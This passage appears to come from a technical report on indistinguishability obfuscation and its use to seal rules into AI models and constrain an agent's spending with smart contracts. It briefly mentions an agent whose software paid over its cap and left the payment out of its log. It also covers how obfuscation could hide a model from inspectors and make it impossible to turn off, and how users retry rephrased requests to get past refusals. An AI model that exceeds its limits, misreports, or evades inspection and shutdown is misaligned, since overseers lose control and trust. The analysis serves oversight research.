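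The best possible obfuscation may still protect a program poorly. No obfuscator can protect *γ* in the program above, so iO can't either. The company also can't tell from the argument whether any other obfuscator could hide its payment key.

### Hiding a key by puncturing it

A proof that iO hides a key needs a second program that computes the same function but lacks the dangerous part of the key. In 2013, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters introduced punctured programming, a general way to construct such a program.

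Suppose the payment service pays only if a request *m* arrives with the right 256-bit approval code, F_K(*m*). F is a pseudorandom function, so its outputs look random to anyone without the key *K*. The company and the payment service both know *K*. The company gives the agent an obfuscated copy of program A, which contains *K*. Program A outputs F_K(*m*) if *m* is for 1,000 dollars or less, and "refused" otherwise.

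Now let *m*\* be a request for 5,000 dollars. The proof that the agent can't find the approval code for *m*\* has four steps.

1. Make a "punctured" key *K*\* that can compute the code for every request except *m*\*. Even to somebody who holds *K*\*, the missing code F_K(*m*\*) looks random.
2. Write program B, which is identical to program A except that it contains *K*\* instead of *K*. The two programs have the same output on every input, because both refuse *m*\* before they use the key.
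3. By the definition of iO, nobody can tell the obfuscated copies of A and B apart. If the agent could find the code for *m*\* from A but not from B, this difference would distinguish them.
4. The agent can't find the code from B, because B contains only *K*\*. So it can't find the code from A.

Program B exists only in the proof, and the company always distributes program A. But the company must pad program A to the size of program B, because iO's guarantee covers only programs of equal size.

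Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to build a function with such keys. A generator stretches one random seed into two, labelled 0 and 1, then stretches each of those into two more, and so on, forming a tree. For the three-bit input 101, the output is the seed reached by following branches 1, 0 and 1. To puncture the key at 101, its owner hands over only the seeds labelled 0, 11 and 100, which are enough to compute the other seven outputs. The output for 101 can't be computed from them because it comes from the seed labelled 10, which is missing. For 256-bit inputs, a punctured key contains 256 seeds, or 8,192 bytes at 32 bytes each.

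The payment program is an easy case because it refuses *m*\* anyway. Sahai and Waters also built public-key encryption, where the obfuscated program is the public key and has to accept every message. The program uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a random 128-bit value *r* into a 256-bit value *t*, and outputs *t* together with the message masked by F_K(*t*). In one ciphertext, the proof replaces *t* with a truly random 256-bit value, which nobody can detect if the generator is secure. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so almost certainly no input makes the program compute F_K at the new value. The proof can then puncture the key there, which makes the value masking the message look random.

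In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, Jain and Jin call iO a "central hub" of theoretical cryptography and list other tools that cryptographers have since built from it, including key exchange among many parties, very short proofs and software watermarks.

The four-step proof fixes *m*\* in advance, but a real agent could study the program before choosing which payment to forge. The simplest repair is to guess the agent's choice. If requests are *n* bits long, the guess is right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the guarantee weakens by a factor of 2ⁿ.

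### From multilinear maps to standard assumptions

For twelve years nobody knew how to build iO efficiently. In 2013 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and four colleagues, including Sahai and Waters, published the first plausible construction. It uses multilinear maps, which hide numbers inside codes. Anyone can still add the hidden numbers, multiply them up to a fixed number of times and check whether the final result is zero. The construction represents a program as a long product of matrices, encodes the matrices and uses the zero check to read the output.

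The available multilinear maps turned out to leak secret information. When a result was zero, the check also revealed a number that depended on the secret values behind the codes, and attackers could combine many such numbers to learn about those values. In 2016 Sahai, Eric Miles and Mark Zhandry used this leak to attack several iO candidates. They found pairs of programs that computed the same function but had scrambled versions that an attacker could tell apart, which the definition of iO forbids. Researchers then proposed repairs, but more attacks followed.

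Mahmoody and colleagues explained part of the difficulty by showing that no construction can produce iO from a hash function used as a black box, meaning only through its inputs and outputs, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. For richer components, including ordinary groups and multilinear maps that allow only a fixed number of multiplications, finding a black-box construction would be as hard as building public-key encryption from one-way functions, which researchers have tried and failed to do for decades. These barriers apply only to black-box constructions. The approach that eventually worked avoids them by running an encryption scheme's own code inside the scheme.

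In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. (This is a different Jain from the one who worked with Jin.)

| Assumption | What must be hard | Efficient quantum attack known? | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SXDH, on bilinear groups | Telling *g*ᵃᵇ from a random element, given *g*, *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ | Yes | Replaced by DLIN, a similar assumption |
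| Learning with errors (LWE) | Solving linear equations that all have small errors | No | Removed in 2021 |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN), modulo a large prime | Solving linear equations when a few have completely random errors | No | Still needed |
| A local pseudorandom generator | Telling the generator's output from random bits | No | Replaced in 2024 by another form of LPN |

A bilinear group is a multilinear map that allows only one multiplication. Its "pairing" combines a code for *a* with a code for *b* to give a code for *ab*, which nobody can multiply again. Cryptographers have used bilinear groups since about 2000, and these groups have resisted attacks much better than the multilinear maps of 2013.

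In LPN, the equations have ℓ unknowns and the share of wrong equations is 1/ℓ^δ, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With 10,000 unknowns and δ = 1/2, one equation in a hundred has a random error. The local generator must stretch *n* random bits into *n*^(1+τ) bits, where τ > 0, while each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. With *n* = 10,000 and τ = 1/2, it would produce a million bits, and each might depend on only five or so input bits.

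Jain, Lin and Sahai assume that all four problems are "subexponentially" hard, which means that attacks must take at least about 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for some constant *c* greater than zero. This is stronger than the usual assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time attacks. They also assume that LWE is hard even when the errors are extremely small compared with the modulus. Smaller errors make LWE easier to solve, so in that respect their assumption is riskier than the one behind ML-KEM.

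The same three authors removed the need for LWE in 2021. In 2024 Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan replaced the local generator with sparse LPN, in which each equation contains only a few unknowns. The best-founded constructions now rely on bilinear groups and two forms of LPN.

### How the assumptions lead to iO

The route uses functional encryption, in which each key belongs to some function *F*. The key's holder can learn *F*(*x*) from an encrypted *x* but nothing else about *x*, whereas a key in ordinary encryption reveals the whole message.

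In 2015 two groups of researchers discovered how to turn functional encryption into iO. To obfuscate a program *C* with a three-bit input, the programmer encrypts *C* together with an empty list of input bits and publishes a few function keys. The first key turns this ciphertext into two new ones, one containing *C* and the bit 0, the other containing *C* and the bit 1. To run *C* on 101, a user keeps the second ciphertext and uses the next two keys to extend the list to 10 and then to 101. A final key outputs *C*(101) without showing the user *C* itself.

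Each key has to compute the encryption for the next level. If encrypting took as long as running the function, each level would be several times larger than the one below it, and the scheme would grow exponentially with the number of input bits. The functional encryption therefore has to be compact, meaning that encryption time grows much more slowly than the size of the function. Most work after 2015 went into building compact schemes from believable assumptions. Buterin describes an alternative that bootstraps full iO from XiO, an obfuscator whose output only has to be slightly smaller than a table of the program's results for every possible input.

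Jain, Lin and Sahai used bilinear groups to build compact functional encryption. One pairing can evaluate only quadratic formulas on hidden numbers, because it allows a single multiplication. They reduced arbitrary programs to simple formulas by having the user compute a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of a program that works for only one input. Garbling needs more randomness than a compact ciphertext can hold, so the ciphertext contains a short seed, which the local generator expands.

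The generator's formulas still multiply more than two seed bits together, which is too many for a pairing. To solve this, the encryptor publishes the seed masked by LPN equations. Each seed bit then equals a public number minus a simple formula in a much shorter secret, apart from occasional errors. The encryptor multiplies parts of this short secret together in advance and encrypts the products, which leaves one multiplication for the pairing. Errors are rare and each of the generator's outputs depends on few seed bits, so only a few outputs are wrong and the encryptor can include the corrections in compressed form.

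This chain is too slow to run in practice, but it settled a question open since 2001 by showing that iO exists if the assumptions hold.

### A loss that grows with the input

According to Jain and Jin, the security reduction for every general-purpose iO construction loses a factor exponential in the length of the program's input, so the proven security is much weaker than the underlying problem's hardness.

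The loss comes from how these proofs compare two programs. For the two formulas above, the proof uses a mixed program that computes *x*² + 2*x* + 1 for inputs below some number *i* and (*x* + 1)² for the rest. Raising *i* by one changes how the program handles a single input, and under the assumptions, nobody can notice the change. The proof has to repeat this for every input, which takes 2⁶⁴ steps if *x* is a 64-bit number, and the attacker's possible advantage adds up over all of them.

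For a program that reads a 256-bit payment request, the security proof loses a factor of about 2²⁵⁶. The underlying problem must therefore withstand 2³⁸⁴ operations to guarantee 128 bits of security. If attacking a problem of size *k* takes 2^√*k* operations, *k* has to be 147,456, compared with 16,384 if there were no loss. The program's author must also fix the maximum input length in advance, so the proofs don't cover a program that reads logs of unlimited length.

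Some loss of this sort may be unavoidable. If two programs agree on every input except one, an attacker who knows that input can tell the obfuscated versions apart by running them. This doesn't break iO, because the programs compute different functions. But a reduction that turns any successful attacker into a solver for a hard problem would seem to work with this trivial attacker too, and would then solve the problem easily. To avoid this, the reduction apparently has to check that the two programs agree on every input, and the obvious way to do that is to try them all. Jain and Jin stress that this argument is informal.

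Jain and Jin's 2022 paper replaces the check with a short mathematical proof. For example, we can prove that (*x* + 1)² equals *x*² + 2*x* + 1 without trying 2⁶⁴ numbers, by expanding the bracket to *x*(*x* + 1) + (*x* + 1), then *x*² + *x* + *x* + 1, then *x*² + 2*x* + 1. Jain and Jin show that a short proof of this kind, written in propositional logic, translates into a short series of circuits. Each circuit differs from the last in only a few gates, and the old and new gates compute the same function. They obfuscate the circuit gate by gate, so the security proof can swap one small group of gates at a time. The security loss then depends on the size of that group, not on the length of the input.

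Jain and Jin also extended the method to programs that accept inputs of any length, if a logical theory called PV can prove that the two programs always give the same output. This probably covers many uses of punctured programs, because they built a puncturable function for which PV can prove that puncturing the key leaves the program's outputs unchanged.

The method doesn't help if two programs agree but no short proof of this exists. It also needs an existing iO scheme for small circuits, along with LWE and one-way functions. The small-circuit scheme and the one-way functions must still be subexponentially secure. Jain and Jin consider this a technical limitation that later work could remove.

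### Quantum computers and the lattice candidates

The Jain-Lin-Sahai construction and its successors all use bilinear groups, which cryptographers build from elliptic curves. Shor's algorithm would therefore break the SXDH and DLIN assumptions, and the security proof would no longer guarantee anything.

Anybody can keep a copy of an obfuscated program and attack it once a quantum computer is available, much as in "harvest now, decrypt later". The company can replace a payment key in the program before then, but it can't replace a secret that has to last, such as a confidential method built into the program.

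Replacing the bilinear groups with lattices has proved difficult. Most lattice candidates run the program under fully homomorphic encryption, which leaves the result encrypted, and then publish a hint that decrypts only that result. The hint must not reveal anything about the secret key or the program. Plain LWE isn't known to guarantee this, so designers add a new assumption that their kind of hint is safe.

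These new assumptions have a mixed record. Several candidates from 2020 and 2021 relied on the assumption that encryption stays secure even when an encrypted copy of its own key is published along with some further leakage. In 2021 Samuel Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to some of these assumptions as stated, although this did not directly break the obfuscators. Evasive LWE, a later family of assumptions, is roughly that certain hints help an attacker only in the one obvious way. In *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More*, Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal (2026) describe such assumptions as complex and "now under scrutiny". For their own scheme they chose a 2025 obfuscator by Cini and colleagues, which relies on another variant, equivocal LWE. Equivocal LWE has had about a year of public examination, compared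 with two decades for LWE.

*Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026) explains diamond iO, a candidate scheme that gains speed by relying on less tested assumptions. It gives each wire of the circuit a public matrix *B* and encodes the bit *m* on that wire as *s*(*B* − *mG*) + *e*, where *s* is secret, *G* is a fixed public matrix and *e* is a small error. This encoding looks like a set of LWE equations. Anyone can combine the encodings of two wires to get the encoding of their sum or product, but multiplying requires knowing one of the two bits. The scheme therefore first encrypts the sensitive data homomorphically, then puts the encrypted bits, which are safe to reveal, on the wires. A final step decrypts the result only if the user has done the computation correctly.

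Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of post-quantum iO in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*. They say it has solid security proofs, but they find it largely impractical and leave obfuscation out of their own implementation. The proofs are only as convincing as their assumptions, however. Although the lattice candidates are more likely to resist quantum attacks than those that use bilinear groups, they are also more likely to be broken by ordinary cryptanalysis in the next few years.

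Local mixing, which Ran Canetti and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't use lattices. It repeatedly replaces a small piece of a circuit with a different piece that does the same job, until little trace of the original layout remains. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) explains that security would follow from a fairly weak form of obfuscation for random circuits and a separate assumption about pseudorandomness. The paper outlines a version for quantum circuits but doesn't supply a working one. There is some reason for caution, because Muraleedharan and colleagues report that other researchers used machine learning to attack related methods that obfuscate quantum circuits with dummy and disguised gates.

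### The mathematical results of 2026

Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices does not affect candidates that use plain LWE, but that is not evidence for the extra assumption about hints. Designers who switch to structured lattices to save time would also take on the risk from this algorithm. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin named local mixing as one of two existing alternatives to lattices that he would like researchers to develop.

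The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is harder to assess, because constructions of iO depend heavily on subexponential hardness. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithms as 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)). They show that many results based on ETH survive, in slightly weaker form, under an older hypothesis from 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this claim.

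They also appear too slow to contradict the assumptions behind iO. The new algorithms apply most directly to the local generator, because each of its output bits gives a condition on a few bits of the seed, which makes finding the seed a puzzle much like 3-SAT. But the assumption only requires attacks to take at least 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for some *c*, which can be well below 1. With a million-bit seed and *c* = 1/2, that is 2^(1,000) steps. The new algorithms would take about 2^(967,000) steps if the constant hidden in their running-time formula is 1.

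The same techniques may lead to attacks on other problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes one on structured LWE with secrets made up of zeros and ones. ChatGPT wrote the document with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, and it has not been peer reviewed. The attack depends on a theorem from the new work, and the document does not claim that it is practical. Its running time is again only slightly subexponential, so even if the attack is correct, it would not rule out the hardness that iO needs. Nobody appears to have published a full analysis of how the refutation affects the assumptions behind iO.

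## Could obfuscation build a rule into an AI model?

The payment program described above is tiny, but the same idea could in principle apply to an entire AI model. Suppose a developer wants to let others run its model on their own computers, but only for permitted purposes. If it publishes the weights along with a program that checks each request, users can delete the check and keep the weights. The developer could instead run the model on its own server, but then users must trust the developer with their data, and it can change or withdraw the model at any time. Obfuscation might let users run the model on their own computers without being able to remove the check.

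### A model sealed together with its rule

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for "open, monetizable and loyal", defines this goal precisely. To run the model on an input *x*, a user sends the owner *h*(*x*), an encrypted version of the input, and receives a permission string *σ*(*h*(*x*)), such as a signature. The model gives an accurate answer only if the input arrives with its permission string. It must be hard both to recover the ordinary model from the published one and to produce a permission string without the owner's secret key. But if *h*(*x*) hides the input from the owner, the owner can charge for an answer but can't judge whether the request is harmful. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) extends the idea to openly available models that run only with the approval of the community that built them.

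In *MachinaIO*, Sora and Enrico propose a research team within the Ethereum Foundation to make obfuscation practical. In a draft section, they imagine an artificial general intelligence that runs on everyone's encrypted data. Anyone could run it, but a sealed program would control which results were decrypted. Patients could then allow a model to use their medical records to design cancer drugs but not dangerous viruses.

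The most direct version would put the weights, their key and the rule in one obfuscated program. That program would have to do all the model's arithmetic in obfuscated form, which is far too slow. Sora and Enrico therefore follow a 2013 design that runs most of the computation under fully homomorphic encryption. Jeremy Kun (2024) explains that this encryption lets anyone add and multiply encrypted values. For single bits, addition is the logic gate XOR and multiplication is AND, and these two gates are enough to build any program.

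The sealed model would then work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes them with a small obfuscated program that contains the decryption key.
2. The user runs the encrypted model on a request and gets an encrypted answer.
3. The user computes a short proof that this answer came from the right model and that the request satisfies the rule.
4. The obfuscated program checks the proof and decrypts the answer only if the proof is valid.

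Step 3 is necessary because the key decrypts anything encrypted under it. Without a proof, the user could submit the encrypted weights and get the whole model decrypted.

The idea of confining an AI system with homomorphic encryption, which Garfinkel's survey also mentions, is older: Paul Christiano suggested it in 2010.

### What the rule can depend on

The simplest rule depends only on the input. For example, the program could refuse any request that mentions certain viruses, but a user could disguise the request. Theoretical results suggest that no filter much weaker than the model it guards can catch every disguised request. They also suggest that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find. Obfuscation makes a rule hard to remove but doesn't make a vague rule precise. A program can check whether a payment exceeds 1,000 dollars much more reliably than whether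 a molecule is meant as a medicine.

A second kind of rule requires a signature from a licensing body. To check it, the sealed program needs only the body's public key, which isn't secret. The body could sign each request, or it could sign a licence naming a hospital's public key, and the hospital would then sign its own requests. This leaves the difficult judgement to people, who can ask how the answer will be used.

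The program could also require proof that some condition holds. This is closely related to witness encryption, in which anyone who can prove a given statement can decrypt the message. gubsheep's *Programmable Cryptography (Part 1)* gives the example of a mathematics prize held in a wallet of 1,000 bitcoins that opens only for somebody with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. For the supply-ordering agent, the condition could be that a witnessed log already contains the request. The model then could not produce a readable order that nobody had logged.

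Witness encryption follows almost directly from iO. The sender obfuscates a program that contains the message and outputs it only when the input is a valid proof. If no valid proof exists, this program behaves exactly like one that contains no message and never outputs anything, so iO hides the message.

That argument fails if a valid proof exists but is hard to find, which is the usual situation in oversight. A valid signature on a forbidden request exists as a string of bits, even though nobody can find it without the secret key. A program that accepts this signature is therefore not equivalent to one that always refuses the request, so iO's guarantee doesn't cover the pair. The short proofs in step 3 have the same weakness, because false proofs exist but are hard to find.

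Designers can use special signature schemes that let a security proof replace the public key with an indistinguishable one under which the forbidden request has no valid signature. The proof then works much like the puncturing argument described earlier. Or they can assume something stronger than iO, as Suegami does in *Cryptographic Obfuscation for Smart Contracts* with "extractable" witness encryption, which guarantees that anyone who can decrypt the message must know a valid proof. Suegami, the Sora of the MachinaIO proposal, acknowledges that most candidates for witness encryption need nonstandard assumptions.

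### Why a sealed program can't count

A developer may want to limit how many answers a user gets, partly to prevent imitation. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can pay for many answers and train a new model on them. The new model would not have the rule. If imitation takes ten million answers and each costs one cent, the attacker pays $100,000 plus the cost of training.

But an obfuscated program can't enforce this limit by itself, just as it can't enforce the agent's daily cap. The program could return an encrypted counter with each answer and require the user to include it in the next request, but the user could save the counter at zero and submit that copy every time. Suegami notes that the program can't reject an earlier state.

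Restarting also helps a user get around a refusal. The user can return the model to its earlier state and reword the request, 10,000 times if necessary. The model has no record of the previous attempts, so they can't make it more likely to refuse the next one.

The program has no clock either. If a trusted authority signs the date, the program can enforce "no answers before 1 January 2028", because a valid timestamp shows that the day has arrived, but it can't enforce "no answers after 1 January 2028", because the user can keep presenting an old timestamp. For the same reason, a licensing body can't withdraw a licence from a copy running offline.

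A shared ledger such as a blockchain can supply the missing memory. The ledger gives each request a unique number, and the program answers a request only if given evidence that the ledger contains it under that number. The program must also derive any random choices from the numbered request, so that rerunning an old request gives the same answer. Otherwise, users could rerun a request until they got an answer they preferred. If the ledger accepts at most 100 requests a day from a user, that user gets at most 100 new answers a day. The ledger can also stop accepting requests when the licence expires.

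Suegami's scheme uses an existing blockchain in roughly this way. It assumes that most of the validators, the computers that maintain the chain, are honest, because a dishonest majority could write a second history and give the user fresh numbers. Users who contribute inputs to the same run must also encrypt them jointly, and at least one of these users must be honest.

Another solution uses one-shot signatures, which Muraleedharan and colleagues describe. The secret key is a quantum state that nobody can copy and that signing destroys. A licensing body could certify 100 of a user's public keys, and the sealed model could require every request to carry a signature that matches one of them. The user could then get answers to only 100 different requests, and no ledger would be needed. But the user would need a quantum computer that can store the secret keys, and the known constructions of one-shot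 signatures depend on iO.

### The cost of sealing a model

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active weight. A model with 100 billion active weights therefore does about 10¹¹ of these pairs of operations per token. With 8-bit numbers, each pair takes very roughly 500 logic gates, so one token takes about 5 × 10¹³ gates.

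In early iO constructions, the overhead grew as about *s*^10.92, where *s* is the size of the program written as a logical formula. In 2014 Prabhanjan Ananth and colleagues reduced this to about *s*⁵. According to Muraleedharan and colleagues, the newest scheme has a quasilinear overhead, so the obfuscated program's size grows only slightly faster than the original's. The table applies each growth rate to a small program and to the model's processing of one token, leaving out constant factors.

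| Growth rate | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 5 × 10¹³ (one token) |
|---|---|---|
| *s*^10.92 | 6 × 10³² | 4 × 10¹⁴⁹ |
| *s*⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁶⁸ |
| *s* log₂ *s* | 10⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The constant factors are enormous, so the last row is less manageable than it looks. Muraleedharan and colleagues found the overhead too large even for their own circuits, which are far smaller than a language model.

In *Idea* (2015), Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues tested an implementation of the first iO candidate and judged it far from practical. By 2017 researchers could obfuscate a function with about 62,000 gates and 12 input bits in under four hours. Running the obfuscated function once took about an hour, or 17 gates a second. At that speed, generating one token would take about 92,000 years. A normal server takes perhaps a fiftieth of a second, which is about fourteen orders of magnitude faster. The 2017 system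 also relied on the leaky multilinear maps described earlier.

Diamond iO, the newer lattice scheme mentioned earlier, handles inputs more efficiently than older designs. The obfuscator publishes two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and the user multiplies together the ones that match the input. With *L* input bits, 2*L* matrices are enough for all 2^*L* possible inputs. The multiplication also changes the secret inside the encoding, so each input has a different secret. If two inputs shared a secret, an attacker could subtract one encoding from the other and recover the secret.

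Obfuscation still takes a great deal of time and storage. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, based on an interview with the MachinaIO team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so anyone could run the program on all of them and list the results. A function of four bits needs no more than about ten gates per bit of output, compared with 5 × 10¹³ gates for a token. The number of gates therefore differs by more than twelve orders of magnitude, before counting the time per gate.

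The implementation also left out parts of the scheme. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami (2025) says the implementation supported only linear operations on encrypted data, hid a key instead of a whole circuit, and may have used optimistic security settings.

The full scheme would be much slower. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its method makes the conversion from functional encryption to iO at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. With this method, the conversion accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated running time, and functional encryption takes up nearly all the rest. Even if the conversion took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, about two million times the age of the universe. The scheme's security also depends on another new lattice assumption, all-product LWE.

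Sora and Enrico propose obfuscating only the key and the proof check, which makes the task much smaller. But the program still has to read the proof. Lattice-based proofs take more than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, while Sora and Enrico's implementation accepts only a few bits. Going from four bits to 80,000 makes the input 20,000 times longer. Even if time and size grew only in proportion to the input, the obfuscated program would take about 14 years to produce and fill a million gigabytes.

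They would probably grow faster, because the security loss described earlier means some parameters would have to grow on the order of 2^*L* to match the proof. Sora and Enrico plan to ignore this requirement until they build a production-level application, reasoning that smaller parameters don't automatically make an attack possible. That is sensible for an experiment, but the security proof would no longer apply to the result for a regulator relying on it.

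As of May 2026, PSE, the group that hosts the project, planned in its roadmap *Machina iO* to obfuscate programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of the year. It planned to start work on checking proofs inside iO in the fourth quarter and continue into 2027. Reaching 64 bits would be an advance, because nobody can list the outputs for all 2⁶⁴ inputs, but a 10-kilobyte proof is 1,250 times longer than a 64-bit input.

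### What people can run today

Homomorphic encryption already works on small language models. In 2024 a system called THOR ran BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights that reads text but doesn't write it, on 128 encrypted tokens. This took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The same job normally takes a few milliseconds, so encryption slowed it about 100,000-fold. At that rate, a model with 100 billion active weights would need more than an hour per token. THOR encrypted only the text, and encrypting the weights as well would take longer.

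Homomorphic encryption hides data from the computer that processes it, but it doesn't make anyone follow a rule. The company in the example could send encrypted purchasing records to an outside host. The host would learn nothing about the suppliers, but the model could still order $5,000 worth of paper, so whoever holds the decryption key would have to apply the limit.

In the version that Cheng and colleagues outline, the model's owner keeps that key. A user asks the owner to encrypt an input, runs the encrypted model on their own hardware and sends the result back for decryption. The owner can refuse to encrypt or decrypt, but must stay online for every request, much as if the model ran on the owner's server.

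The owner could also split the key among a committee so that, for example, any five of nine members together can decrypt an answer. Nobody then has to trust a single owner, but any five members can secretly decrypt whatever they like, and if five are offline, nobody gets answers. Sora and Enrico want to use obfuscation mainly to replace such committees.

Functional encryption, described earlier as a step towards iO, comes closer to enforcing a rule. A key could be tied to a function that returns the model's answer if the request is allowed and nothing otherwise. Cheng and colleagues judge functional encryption far too limited for large models. Sora and Enrico cite 2017 benchmarks for a step that could be a major bottleneck in the functional encryption they planned to use. In those benchmarks, the step took 9.4 seconds to process a tree of 1,023 gates, or about 9 milliseconds per gate. At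 that speed, the 5 × 10¹³ gates needed for one token would take more than 14,000 years.

Cheng and colleagues also consider ordinary software obfuscation, which is fast but has no security proof. One of their designs spreads the permission check throughout the model. Many neural networks repeatedly apply the function max(*x*, 0), and the design replaces it with max(*x*, 1 − *v*), where *v* is 1 for a valid permission and 0 otherwise. An invalid permission distorts the calculation in many places, so an attacker can't remove the check by deleting one line of code. But Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break any such scheme eventually.

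The system they actually built, OML 1.0, is designed to detect misuse, not prevent it. Before releasing a copy of the model, the owner trains it to give secret responses to certain secret phrases, with a different set for each recipient. The recipient deposits money and promises to request permission for each public query. Inspectors pose as customers and send the secret phrases. If the model gives the secret response and the recipient didn't request permission for that query, the recipient can lose the deposit. This works only while the phrases stay secret, because a recipient who learns them can filter them out. It also can't detect private use of the model.

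Secure hardware is a substitute for iO that requires less computation. Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) used it to hide a program's contents completely, which software alone can't do for every program.

### Inspecting a sealed model

Obfuscating a model may also make it harder to oversee. Researchers look for hidden aims by examining a model's weights and the signals inside it as it runs, and obfuscation would hide both. gubsheep describes an extreme case in which an artificial general intelligence runs as an obfuscated program on a blockchain. Nobody would be able to read its thoughts or turn it off.

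The developer could give inspectors the ordinary weights before sealing the model, and a zero-knowledge proof could later show that the sealed version contains the same weights. However, better inspection methods may appear after the sealing. Inspectors could use them only if somebody had kept a copy of the original weights, which a thief could steal and run without the rule.

Developers could also build an inspection channel into the sealed program. Suegami designed a similar channel to detect money laundering, in which a wallet attaches an encrypted message to every transaction. The message contains a report to the regulator if the transaction breaks the rules and a zero if it doesn't, and the user can't tell which. A sealed model could attach such a message to every answer. The user might not forward it, so the program would have to refuse each new request until the ledger contained the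 previous message. The ledger could also be an off switch, because the model would stop answering new requests if the ledger stopped accepting new entries.

All of this has to be in place before sealing, and whoever seals the model learns the secrets inside it. Suegami suggests dividing the task among several parties so that the secrets stay safe if at least one of them is honest. The parties would run the obfuscator itself under homomorphic encryption, which would further slow what is already the slowest step described here.

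## What rules can a smart contract enforce on an AI agent?

A blockchain can keep the running total that an obfuscated program can't, because many computers hold the same record and no single computer can rewind it. The company in the example could put its agent's money into a smart contract, a program that a blockchain stores and runs, and write the $1,000 daily cap into the contract's code.

### How a blockchain agrees on one history

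A blockchain is a tamper-evident log that many computers, called nodes, maintain together. Each block contains a batch of transactions and the hash of the previous block. A transaction is a signed instruction to move money or run a contract. If it runs a contract, it names the contract, the function to run and the values to use. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) points out that nodes that start from the same state and process the same transactions always compute the same result.

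The nodes therefore only have to agree on which transactions to run and in what order. If a contract holds 300 dollars and the agent has signed two payments of 200 dollars, only the first one run can succeed. On Ethereum, the most widely used blockchain for smart contracts, computers called validators vote on each block. A validator must lock up a stake of at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and its vote counts in proportion to that stake. A block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the total stake support it, normally after about 13 minutes.

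The two-thirds rule lets the system tolerate dishonesty by just under a third of its validators. Suppose there are 100 validators with equal votes and a block needs 67 votes. Finalising two conflicting blocks would take 134 votes, so at least 34 validators would have to vote for both, which honest validators never do. If 33 are dishonest, they can't finalise conflicting blocks, and if they stop voting, the other 67 can carry on. If 34 are dishonest, they can halt the chain by not voting. They can also finalise two conflicting blocks by voting for both while the 66 honest validators are split evenly, which gives each block 67 votes. Ethereum punishes double voting by destroying part or all of the validator's stake.

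Bitcoin weights participants by computing power instead of deposits and needs honest participants to control most of that power. A payment is never strictly final, but it becomes harder to reverse with each new block. The formula in Bitcoin's 2008 white paper gives an attacker with 10 percent of the computing power about a 0.02 percent chance of reversing a payment after six blocks. An attacker with 30 percent still has about a 4 percent chance after ten blocks.

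Dishonest validators can delay or leave out the agent's payments, but they can't invent one, because they don't have its signing key. (Most blockchains still use elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge.)

Every node repeats every computation, so Ethereum charges for each step in units called gas. A payment through a simple contract might use 80,000 gas. If each unit costs one billionth of an ether and ether trades at $3,000, the fee is 24 cents. When the network is busy and the gas price rises fiftyfold, the fee is $12. Allen and colleagues report that rollups, which process transactions elsewhere and post a short proof to Ethereum, can cut fees by up to 99 percent.

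A language model needs far too much computation to run inside a contract. The model described earlier, with 100 billion active weights, does about 10¹¹ multiplications and additions per token, which would use at least 8 × 10¹¹ gas. Ethereum's limit at the end of 2025 was 60 million gas per block, so one token would use the network's entire capacity for almost two days. A contract therefore can't use a model to judge whether payments were sensible, though it can add them up.

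The company could also use a consortium blockchain, which Garfinkel defines as one that only approved parties may help run. Seven organisations, including the company and its auditor, could run one that still works correctly if two of them are dishonest. They could keep the records private and charge no fees, but they would need a bank or token issuer to honour the payments.

### The daily cap as a contract

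The cap needs only a few lines:

```
contract SpendingCap
    agent = public key of the agent's software
    limit = 1000
    day   = 0
    spent = 0

    function pay(recipient, amount)
        require caller is agent
        today = whole days since 1 January 1970
        if today > day
            day   = today
            spent = 0
        require spent + amount <= limit
        spent = spent + amount
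        send amount to recipient
```

If the condition after "require" is false, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction and undoes any changes it has made.

On 4 March the agent has already spent 790 dollars when it asks to pay a supplier 80 dollars. The request has the agent's signature and the day has not changed. The new total of 870 dollars is within the limit, so the contract records it and sends the money. The agent then asks to pay 250 dollars, which would bring the total to 1,120. The second condition fails, so the contract sends nothing and the recorded total stays at 870. In the audit described earlier, the company's own software let the 250-dollar payment through and left it out of its log.

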